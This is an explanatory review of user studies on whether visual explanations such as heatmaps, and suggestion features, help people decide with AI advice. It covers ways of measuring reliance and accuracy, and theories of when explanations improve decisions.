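# Do visualisations and suggestions help people decide with AI? What user studies find

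## The aids, the tasks and the ways of measuring help

AI decision support is software that offers a person an answer or a proposal and leaves the final decision to that person. A radiologist may see a program's assessment of a scan before signing the report, and a worker sorting photographs may find a category already filled in. Many of these systems add visual aids, which show why the system gave its answer or what the data look like, or suggestion features, which propose a label, a wording or a next step. User studies test whether people do better with these aids than without them, and the results depend heavily on how researchers define "better".

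One example illustrates most of the ideas in this section. A student looks at a Raven matrix, a puzzle made of a grid of small drawings with one missing, picks the missing drawing from eight candidates, and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The student then sees the AI's pick and may change the answer. Finally, the student sees a heatmap, a layer of colour over the drawings that marks the parts that most influenced the AI's pick, and may change the answer again.

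*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this sequence with 27 master's students, who saw heatmaps in one block of puzzles and written explanations from a language model in the other. Across both kinds of explanation, the students solved 37.0% of the puzzles on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence at the three stages was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The explanations would have seemed successful if the study had measured only confidence, or had compared only the first and last stages. The results show no sign that the explanations affected accuracy, though a study with so few people could have missed a small effect.

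### Visual aids

The heatmap in this example, also called a saliency map, is the most familiar visual explanation. Cohen and colleagues made theirs by occlusion, the easiest method to follow. They blanked out a square of 20 by 20 pixels, ran the network again and noted how much its score for its original answer changed. They repeated this, moving the square 10 pixels at a time, until they had covered the whole drawing. For each pixel, they added up the changes from all the squares that had covered it, then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1 and turned them into colours. Perturbation methods such as this one are based on the idea, explained in *FAME* (2026), that disturbing an important part of an image should lower the score for the correct class.

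This method limits what a viewer can learn from the map. It keeps the size of each change but drops its sign, so a region gets the same colour whether covering it raised or lowered the score. The rescaling also gives the strongest spot on every map the hottest colour, even if covering that spot barely changed the score.

Gradient methods use calculus to produce a similar map. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) traces the approach to work by Simonyan and colleagues in 2014. The approach is fast because it needs only a few backward passes through the network, whereas occlusion on an image 200 pixels square would take 361 separate runs at the settings above. However, gradient methods require access to the network's internals. A later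 variant, SmoothGrad, reduces visual noise by averaging the maps from several noisy copies of the image.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists another family, activation methods, which weigh the network's internal feature maps (grids that record where a pattern appears in the image). Grad-CAM, which belongs to this family, was used in 57.4% of the 68 user studies of saliency maps that Müller (2024) reviewed in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Any saliency map shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but not how the network used them. For example, a highlighted patch on a bird's wing is equally consistent with a model that responds to the wing's markings and one that responds to its outline.

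Other visual aids do without highlighted pixels:

- A nearest-example display puts similar past cases, with their known labels, next to the new one, so that the user can compare them by eye.
- A probability display gives the model's estimate for each possible answer. If the model puts 48% on one species and 45% on another, the bare answer hides how close the call was.
- An overview picture lays out a whole data set at once, usually with similar items close together.

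In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a program that gives an overview of short videos of simulated robots. It groups similar movements into a tree and draws the tree as a ring. Users can click an outer segment to select a whole group of movements or an inner one to select a single video.

### Suggestion features

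A suggested label fills in a category for an item, and the annotator confirms or corrects it. Autocomplete proposes the next words of a text, and the writer accepts them with a keystroke or types over them. Because both features propose what the user has to produce, a user can finish the task by accepting without looking, and any error in the proposal then becomes an error in the result.

Other aids suggest which data points to look at. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) gave participants a map of a fictional city that showed social media posts as dots, and asked them to flag the posts about illness. The system learned from each participant's clicks which posts seemed relevant and highlighted others like them. Some participants saw plain dots, while others saw the keyword behind the suggestion, a confidence percentage, or both.

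The robot interface of Kompatscher and colleagues uses grey lines in the ring to connect movements that the user might compare next. To choose these pairs, the program uses three small networks that each predict how much the user will like a movement. It looks for pairs on which their predictions differ, since this is a rough sign of what the networks have yet to learn. The designers hid the predicted scores to avoid swaying the user. A poor suggestion wastes a comparison or leaves part of the data unexplored, but the user still judges the movements.

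### What a study can count as help

Perceived helpfulness is how useful users say an aid is, usually on a rating scale and often alongside ratings of trust, clarity or understanding. These ratings are easy to collect, but they often don't match how well users perform. Confidence is also a rating, but of the user's own answer rather than the aid.

An aid that halves the time per item without changing accuracy has still helped, especially in labelling and writing. Yet Müller found that only 14.7% of the saliency map studies measured solution time, while 77.9% measured accuracy and 13.2% measured how often users agreed with the AI.

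Accuracy also depends on the task. In 54.4% of Müller's studies, participants answered questions about the AI, such as which class it would choose for an image. In 39.7% they judged the image itself, and in the rest they did both. A heatmap could help someone predict a classifier's mistakes without helping them tell two species of bird apart. It would then be more useful to a developer looking for faults than to someone who has to decide which species an image shows.

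Agreement is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. Reliance means letting the AI's answer determine one's own. Reliance is behaviour and trust is an attitude, so people can rely on advice from a source they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best choice available. Asking people how much they rely on a system is a weak substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance correlated with actually following the AI's recommendations at r = 0.425, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

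More reliance is good only if the AI is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Rejecting a right answer is under-reliance, and following a wrong one is over-reliance.

### Measuring who changed their mind

If the user and the AI both answer "cat", the final answer cannot reveal whether the AI had any influence, a point that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes about reliance measures in general. The usual remedy is to ask for an answer before the AI's advice appears and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this design, and both use only cases in which exactly one of the two parties, user or AI, starts out right:

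- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the user's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the user's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures with 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in the text. Relative AI reliance was 38.87% with highlights and 29.59% without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.45% with highlights and 71.87% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People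 in this experiment mostly stuck to their first answer, but the highlights made them somewhat more likely to change it when the AI was right.

One measure can also rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. These intervals are wide and nearly reach zero, so the sizes of the effects are very uncertain, but the directions are what one would expect if examples simply made the AI more persuasive.

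A single combined score can hide whether people got better at catching the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one recommendation and by 3.8 when it came in separate parts. But participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there is no evidence that the gain came from catching the AI's errors.

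Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out two problems with asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. People may anchor on their initial guess, and in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgment before the AI's recommendation arrives. They prefer to study the concurrent set-up, in which the case and the advice appear together. This is closer to much real use, but researchers can't directly observe whether people change their answers after seeing the advice.

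Two simpler measures, both often used, record how much users follow the AI, regardless of whether doing so improves their decisions. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) define the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the AI. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, which gives a weight of 0.5.

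### How reliance turns into accuracy

Three quantities fix the accuracy of the final decisions. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the user ends up giving, and r the error recovery, the share of its wrong answers for which the user still ends with the right one. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Schoeffer and colleagues give the same formula for yes-or-no decisions, as correct adherence plus correct overriding. It also holds for multiple-choice tasks if r counts only cases in which the user finds the right answer, not those in which the user swaps one error for another. In a further experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and reached the right answer on 27.5% of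 the questions it got wrong. The formula gives 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%, which is the accuracy the researchers measured.

An invented example shows why we should look at a and r separately. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right, so p = 0.7. Without an aid, users follow 80% of the AI's right answers and correct half of its wrong ones. With an aid, they follow 90% of the right answers and correct a quarter of the wrong ones.

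| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user follows (of 700) | 560 | 630 |
| AI wrong, user corrects it (of 300) | 150 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| Agreement with the AI | 71.0% | 85.5% |

Agreement includes the wrong answers that users accepted, which rose from 150 without the aid to 225 with it. (Accuracy and agreement match in the first column only because users there corrected exactly half of the errors.) The aid greatly increased reliance but hardly changed accuracy, because users accepted 70 more right answers and caught 75 fewer errors. A study that measured only accuracy would report no effect, while one that measured only agreement would report a large effect without showing whether it was desirable.

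Whether the aid helps or hurts overall depends on the AI's accuracy. If users behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the aid would raise their accuracy from 77.0% to 83.5%. With an AI that was right half the time, it would lower their accuracy from 65.0% to 57.5%.

Researchers often choose p themselves in experiments. The fake-review classifier of Schemmer and colleagues had an accuracy of 86%, but they picked reviews so that it was right on half of them. Cohen and colleagues picked items so that p was 60% in their comparisons between groups. Both did this to collect enough AI errors to study. But the final accuracy in such an experiment does not apply to a system that errs less often. A reader who knows a and r can recalculate it for a different p, but only roughly, because a and r would probably change too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely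 on highly accurate systems and under-rely on weaker ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy can vary at a given rate of agreement with the AI. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a user follows it on seven. If the user follows the seven right answers and overrides the three wrong ones, accuracy is 100%. If the user follows all three wrong answers and overrides three right ones, it is 40%. A user who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would average 58%, below the 70% that the AI reaches alone.

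### Compared with what?

To measure what an aid adds to an AI's answer, a study needs to compare it with prediction-only support, in which people see the answer and nothing else. Cohen and colleagues did this in a second Raven experiment with 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with a heatmap, a written explanation or a probability display. People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The heatmap group did far better than the group without AI, but neither the heatmap nor the other additions had a detectable effect compared with prediction-only support.

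Even in this comparison, the groups differed in more than the heatmap. The heatmap group saw answers from a specialised puzzle-solving network, while the prediction-only group saw an equal mix of answers from that network and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old language model. The researchers matched the number of errors in each group, but one group's errors may have been easier to spot.

Another way to measure help is to compare people's scores with the AI's own. The AI scored 60% here, so the best group, at 60.5%, did about as well as the AI would have done alone. Human-AI synergy means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone, which is a much harder test than beating the unaided person.

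For suggestion features, the equivalent of prediction-only support is the same tool with the suggestions switched off. Ha and colleagues included such groups, who searched the map without AI. Comparing against these groups separates the effect of the suggestions from the effect of having a map.

### Two meanings of feedback

In this literature, "feedback" can mean information given to the user or by the user. With outcome feedback, the system shows the user the correct answer after each decision, so the user can learn where the AI tends to fail. Many experiments withhold it. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback on two practice reviews but not on the 16 that counted, so their participants had little chance to learn from the AI's mistakes.

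Users give preference feedback to train a model. In the standard procedure, as Kompatscher and colleagues describe it, a person sees two behaviours of an AI system and says which is better. Many such judgments train a reward model, a network that predicts what people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward can take more than 700 comparisons, so researchers want overview pictures and suggestions that make the work easier. Accuracy and error recovery have no direct meaning here, because the system is learning the person's preference and there are no correct answers to check against. Researchers instead count how many judgments a person makes in a given time, or they train a system on a task with a known scoring rule and check how well it does.

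### What studies measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how experiments on AI advice measure reliance. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results, all published between 2020 and 2025. Accuracy was the most common behavioural measure, used in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance (13), relative AI reliance (10) and relative self-reliance (9). Under-reliance, agreement and the switch fraction were each used in 8. In 20 of the studies, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice.

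Studies still define the terms differently. Raees and Papangelis distinguish a "traditional" view, based only on whether the user ends up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, from the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. The two differ when a user starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong. This is over-reliance on the traditional view, but the appropriateness view excludes it because the advice did not cause the error. Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour. Ten studies took each of these views, and the remaining two took a "dominance" view, which concerns whether the technology's influence improved or damaged the final decision.

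These counts make the field look more careful than it is, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. In Müller's broader set of saliency map studies, only about one in eight measured agreement at all. Even Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies seldom measured perceived helpfulness alongside behaviour. Eight asked about confidence, and only four asked how useful the AI was. Twenty of the 22 recruited people without special expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

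## Theory: when an aid can improve a decision

In the Raven experiments, heatmaps gave people no detectable advantage over seeing the AI's answer alone. Researchers have several theories of why an aid might fail this way, which suggest different remedies. If a heatmap gives people nothing they can check, designers need another kind of aid. If people could check but don't, designers can change the effort checking takes or the reward for a right answer.

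### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user check whether the AI's answer is correct. Without a way to check, a user can trust the AI blindly, ignore it or solve the task again. None of these lets the person and the AI together do better than the better of the two alone. A useful explanation therefore has to make checking the answer take less effort than solving the task.

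Their main example is a maze. The AI's answer is that a route to the exit exists, and it draws that route. The user follows the line, and if it crosses no wall, the answer is right. Finding a route could require exploring every branch, but checking one only requires following it. The check can confirm that a route exists but cannot rule one out, because there may be another route even if the drawn line crosses a wall.

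To check an AI's identification of a bird, the user has to know what that species' wing looks like and whether the wing in the picture matches. A heatmap that highlights the wing supplies neither piece of knowledge. It might expose a gross fault, such as highlighting the branch instead of the bird, but Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The AI can be wrong even when the heatmap highlights a sensible area. It can also be right when the highlighted area makes no sense, so the user may reject a correct answer, and even a user who avoids that mistake still has to identify the bird unaided.

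In support, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies. They judge that five allowed verification, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did so even without the explanation. This evidence is limited because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were public. Predictions made in advance would be a better test, and they offer one. When people must choose which of three exits has the shortest route, they should benefit from seeing the shortest routes to all three, but not from seeing a route to only one.

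Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation need not help people verify the AI's answer to be useful. A program computes an explanation from the input and the AI's answer, so an ideal reasoner who has both learns nothing new from it. Any benefit must come from helping real people use information they already have, and confirming the answer is only one way to do that. For example, a general warning that the AI is unreliable doesn't verify its answer, but it could lead people to rely on their own judgment when that is better than the AI's.

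Their approach also suggests that some null results may occur because there is little left to gain. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive, and found that most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

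### Is checking worth the effort?

A user who can check an answer may still decide not to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it saves a lot of effort, which it can do only when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to read. Higher rewards for getting the task right should also reduce over-reliance.

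They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people reached alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the AI's pick, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

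In the first experiment, the drawn route reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy in large mazes, but made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, and suggest that these were not hard enough. That may be true, but it points to a weakness in the theory, because unless researchers measure effort beforehand, they can attribute any null result to an explanation that saved too little effort.

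The other experiments varied the explanation and the reward:

- People followed more wrong answers when the route came as written directions ("left, up, right") than when it was drawn.
- In a small exploratory test, the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer, though each met only three.
- Raising the pay from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze reduced over-reliance.
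- Offered 100 credits for working with the AI's bare pick or fewer credits for working with its route as well, people gave up about 17 more credits for the route in medium mazes than in small ones. They gave up about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

These results support the theory for explanations that fully prove the answer. The researchers leave open whether it extends to heatmaps on photographs, which do not provide such proof.

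Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put the choice into a formula. Suppose a right decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task oneself takes effort worth λ. Someone who would be right with probability P_H does best to accept an answer that is right with probability P_AI whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If γ and β are both 10 cents and the effort is worth 2 cents, the last term is 0.1. A person who would be right 80% of the time then does best to accept any answer with at least a 70% chance of being right. Because this person already knows both probabilities, more information about the AI would not help, but less effort or higher stakes would.

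Holstein and colleagues tried to correct the incentive in an experiment with 180 people who classified distorted photographs. Paying a bonus for solving images independently only when the AI had low confidence reduced over-reliance and improved performance. A flat bonus on every image led people to sacrifice accuracy for the bonus.

Other recent models describe how checking changes over time. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), users learn the truth about the AI only when they verify its answers, and using it without verification leaves them with too favourable a view of it. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, assumes that people check less as an assistant seems more reliable. Suppose a user hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this as much weight as ten observed answers. After 20 right answers in a row, the user's estimate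 rises to (10 × 0.8 + 20) / 30, or 93%, so the original warning has much less effect.

Trattner also separates tasks that people can complete by copying the AI's answer from tasks that require a check. A suggested label is easy to copy, so the theory predicts that people will check it less as their trust grows. If users must instead say which change in the evidence would alter the verdict, they have to examine the evidence however reliable the assistant seems. Trattner supports these predictions with simulations, not data from people.

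Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that making checking easier can backfire. Their model describes a rational person who receives advice, understands how reliable it is, and then decides how much more information to gather. Advice can lower the average quality of decisions when three or more states of the world are possible, but not when there are only two.

Their example is a patient for whom treatment may be mildly useful, very useful or harmful. Without advice, the doctor finds tests worth ordering. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip them, even though the tests would have led to better decisions. Skipping them is rational for the doctor, who saves the effort, but the patient may be worse off. Making the advice easier to interpret can also lower decision quality. Experiments with only two possible truths cannot reveal this kind of harm, and researchers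 study yes-or-no decisions most.

### Do people think about the explanation at all?

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, doubt that people weigh each case. They draw on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by fast mental shortcuts and only occasionally by slow analysis. On this view, people rarely study individual explanations. They form a general impression of the AI, and the mere presence of explanations makes it seem competent. Explanations would then increase reliance on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and designers would need to interrupt the use of mental shortcuts.

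The researchers tested three such interruptions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the two ordinary designs, its suggestions and explanations appeared immediately. Of the three thinking-first designs, one asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request.

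| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Thinking-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first more than tripled error recovery but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The accuracy formula from the previous section implies that, on meals the AI got right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the thinking-first ones. Rejecting more good advice nearly cancelled the gain from catching more errors. People using the thinking-first designs still did much worse on the AI's errors than people without AI.

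Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence for this is mixed. People found the thinking-first designs more complex, but the slightly lower ratings these designs got for trust and liking could be due to chance. Still, participants who gave higher ratings for trust and liking tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People liked working without AI least, although it protected them best from the AI's errors. In the maze experiments, by contrast, people paid extra for the aids that reduced over-reliance. A likely reason is that a drawn route saves people effort instead of adding to it, as a forced pause does.

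The benefit also depended on whether people enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, those who do chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute 11% of the time with the thinking-first designs, up from 2%. The rate for other people rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that interrupting people reduces copying, but not that people take explanations as a sign of competence. Every design with AI included explanations, so the experiment could not compare them with predictions alone. Asking people to answer first could also work because they solve the task themselves, even if they read the explanation no more closely. Vasconcelos and colleagues offer another interpretation, that the interruptions make it harder to rely on the AI.

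### Following more or following better

An aid can raise accuracy even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance, which is how often people follow the AI, from its quality, which is how well they choose when to follow it. If people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones in a yes-or-no task, and follow a share A of them, their expected accuracy is

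accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A

where p is again the AI's accuracy. When p is above 50%, following more raises accuracy. When p is exactly 50%, following more changes nothing.

In an invented example, an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. One aid persuades people to follow the AI more often, and another helps them spot its errors.

| | No aid | Persuasive aid | Error-spotting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
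| Answers followed | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 48 | 72 | 57 |
| Wrong answers overridden (of 20) | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 56% | 74% | 74% |

Both aids raise accuracy by 18 points, but people catch two of the AI's errors with the persuasive aid and 17 with the error-spotting aid. The persuasive aid can never take them past 80%, the accuracy they would reach by accepting every answer. With the error-spotting aid, people who follow only 60 of the 100 answers must override at least 20 right ones, so even with perfect judgment they would only match the AI. To beat it, they have to follow more than 2p − 1 of its answers, where p is the AI's accuracy (here, more than 60%), and override more wrong answers than right ones. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would have to follow more than 80%.

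Schoeffer and colleagues applied this framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People with static explanations followed 85.9% of its answers and reached 61.5% accuracy. They were less accurate than the AI because they overrode more right answers than wrong ones. Small samples can hide such failures. If an AI gets seven of ten decisions right, someone who follows seven of its answers at random and overrides the other three has an 18.3% chance of beating it.

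Following the AI more often can also be a sensible strategy. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, but it happens to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance. They would rather judge the strategy by whether the AI was more likely to be right. That is fairer to the user but harder to measure, since researchers need to estimate how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on each kind of case.

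### Does the form suit the task?

Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, concerns how an aid presents information. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) summarises the theory's claim that people solve a problem through a mental picture of it. They can build that picture directly if the display suits the task. Otherwise, they have to translate the display first, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely.

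The written directions in the maze experiments fit the task poorly because readers had to turn a list of words back into a path. Someone naming a bird should get more from labelled example photographs than from a heatmap, because the task is to compare markings. Cognitive fit therefore complements the cost-benefit theory by explaining some of the effort an aid takes to use.

Haag pooled 27 articles and found that the type of explanation alone did not significantly affect how much explanations helped. This counts against the idea that one type is best for every task, but it is only a weak test of cognitive fit, which predicts that the best type depends on the task. A better test would be to give people the same types of explanation for two different tasks and see whether the ranking of the types reverses.

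### Telling the theories apart

The theories' predictions differ most clearly for explanations that people cannot easily check. If explanations work by making the AI's answers easier to check, a useless one should not change behaviour. If they work by making the AI seem competent, even a useless one should lead people to follow more wrong answers.

Evidence for the competence theory is mixed. In the maze experiments, over-reliance was no higher when the AI gave hard-to-read written directions than when it gave only its answer, which counts against the theory. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features known to affect trust, so they may have weakened the effect the theory describes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which some people saw randomly highlighted words. Random highlights raised accuracy by 7 percentage points and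 real ones by 10, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights cannot help anyone check a review. They may have persuaded people to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were, though accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

One aid may have both effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less over-reliance. Sources let the reader check an answer that a fluent explanation can make look authoritative.

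A sharper test would use yes-or-no questions and an AI that is right exactly half the time, so that following it more often could not by itself raise accuracy. One group would see only the AI's answers, a second would also see explanations they could check, and a third would see equally polished explanations they could not check. If people take explanations as a sign that the AI is competent, both explanation groups should follow more wrong answers than the group that sees only answers. If explanations help by letting people verify answers, only the group with checkable explanations should become more accurate, and under the cost-benefit theory its advantage should grow as the questions get harder.

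## Ratings and tests of understanding

Distinguishing between those theories requires experiments in which people make many decisions and the AI makes enough errors to study. Researchers often choose cheaper methods, such as asking users to rate an aid or testing whether they can predict what the model will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of testing one heatmap method at about $50 per task. But these ratings and test results help with choosing an aid only if they also predict better decisions.

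### How rating scales work

On a rating scale, people rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured helpfulness with "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content" and trust with "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". Satisfaction scales combine how well users feel they understand a system with how pleased they are with its explanation.

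Researchers often average the answers to several statements, because the answer to any one of them depends partly on its wording. If the statements measure the same attitude, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others, and researchers can check whether they do. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) point out in *Perceived System Predictability* that a single improvised question doesn't allow this check, and that ratings of explanations typically rely on scales nobody has validated. To measure how predictable a system seems, they wrote their own scale, starting with 60 statements, cutting these to six after expert review and interviews, and testing the result with 200 people.

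Studies also use "satisfaction" to mean different things. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, describes studies that asked how satisfied people were with the explanations overall, the type of picture, the style of explanation or the information provided. Satisfaction scores from two studies may therefore not be comparable.

### A study that relies on ratings

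Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, wanted to make gradient heatmaps less noisy by changing how the network learns. They compared three versions of an image classifier: one trained normally, one trained on images altered slightly to fool it (adversarial training), and one trained adversarially with an added step that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

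They then showed heatmaps from all three versions to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 heatmaps, covering 20 images, without knowing which version produced each one. The sufficiency statement was "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision", and the trust statement was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification". At the end, the students saw the three heatmaps for an image side by side and chose the most comprehensible. The last two rows of the table give the classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, one of the two image collections in the study.

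| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on normal images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on images altered to fool it | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

The students clearly preferred the cleaner heatmaps, and in comments they often called those from ordinary training "too noisy". But they had the least trust in the classifier that was most accurate on normal images. Trusting the other two more would make sense if someone might tamper with the images, but the students judged only by how the heatmaps looked. They never had to predict an answer or catch an error. The study therefore shows that blurring makes heatmaps more convincing, which could be a disadvantage when the classifier is wrong.

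### What people say matters to them

Researchers can also ask people which information they used. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications. Most participants saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test data, and 192 of them also saw one of four kinds of explanation. These 192 ranked the applicant's attributes, such as income, as most important to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. The order was the same whether or not participants enjoyed demanding thought.

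Their behaviour suggests the AI's information mattered more than this ranking implies. The odds that participants agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. Some of this difference may come from the applications themselves, because a model tends to be more confident about clear cases, where people would agree with it anyway.

The overall ranking, which puts the explanation second, is also less certain than it looks. When Cau and Spano split the rankings by the AI's confidence, the AI's information ranked above the explanation for high-confidence predictions and level with it for low-confidence ones, which is hard to reconcile with the overall order. The only consistent result across the analyses is that the applicant's attributes come first.

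Ratings of clarity were also a poor guide to performance. One group saw counterfactual explanations, which show changes to the application that would have reversed the AI's decision. Another group saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had counted. The first group found its explanations harder to understand than the second did, but there is no sign that counterfactuals led to worse decisions. If anything, accuracy was higher with them than without AI, although the difference missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

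### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answer to a new case. Researchers call predicting the answer a proxy task when it replaces the decision the system is meant to support. More than half of the saliency map studies in Müller's review asked participants about the AI instead of the image.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran an early test with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. The network was meant to detect cats and horses in photographs. For each of 14 test photographs, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would report the animal in the test photograph. Half the participants also saw heatmaps on the 12 examples. Nobody saw the test photograph's heatmap, which could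 have given away the answer.

Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without them. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045), and both scores were low. The network was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs, so always predicting an error would have scored 57.1%. The heatmaps did not detectably change participants' confidence.

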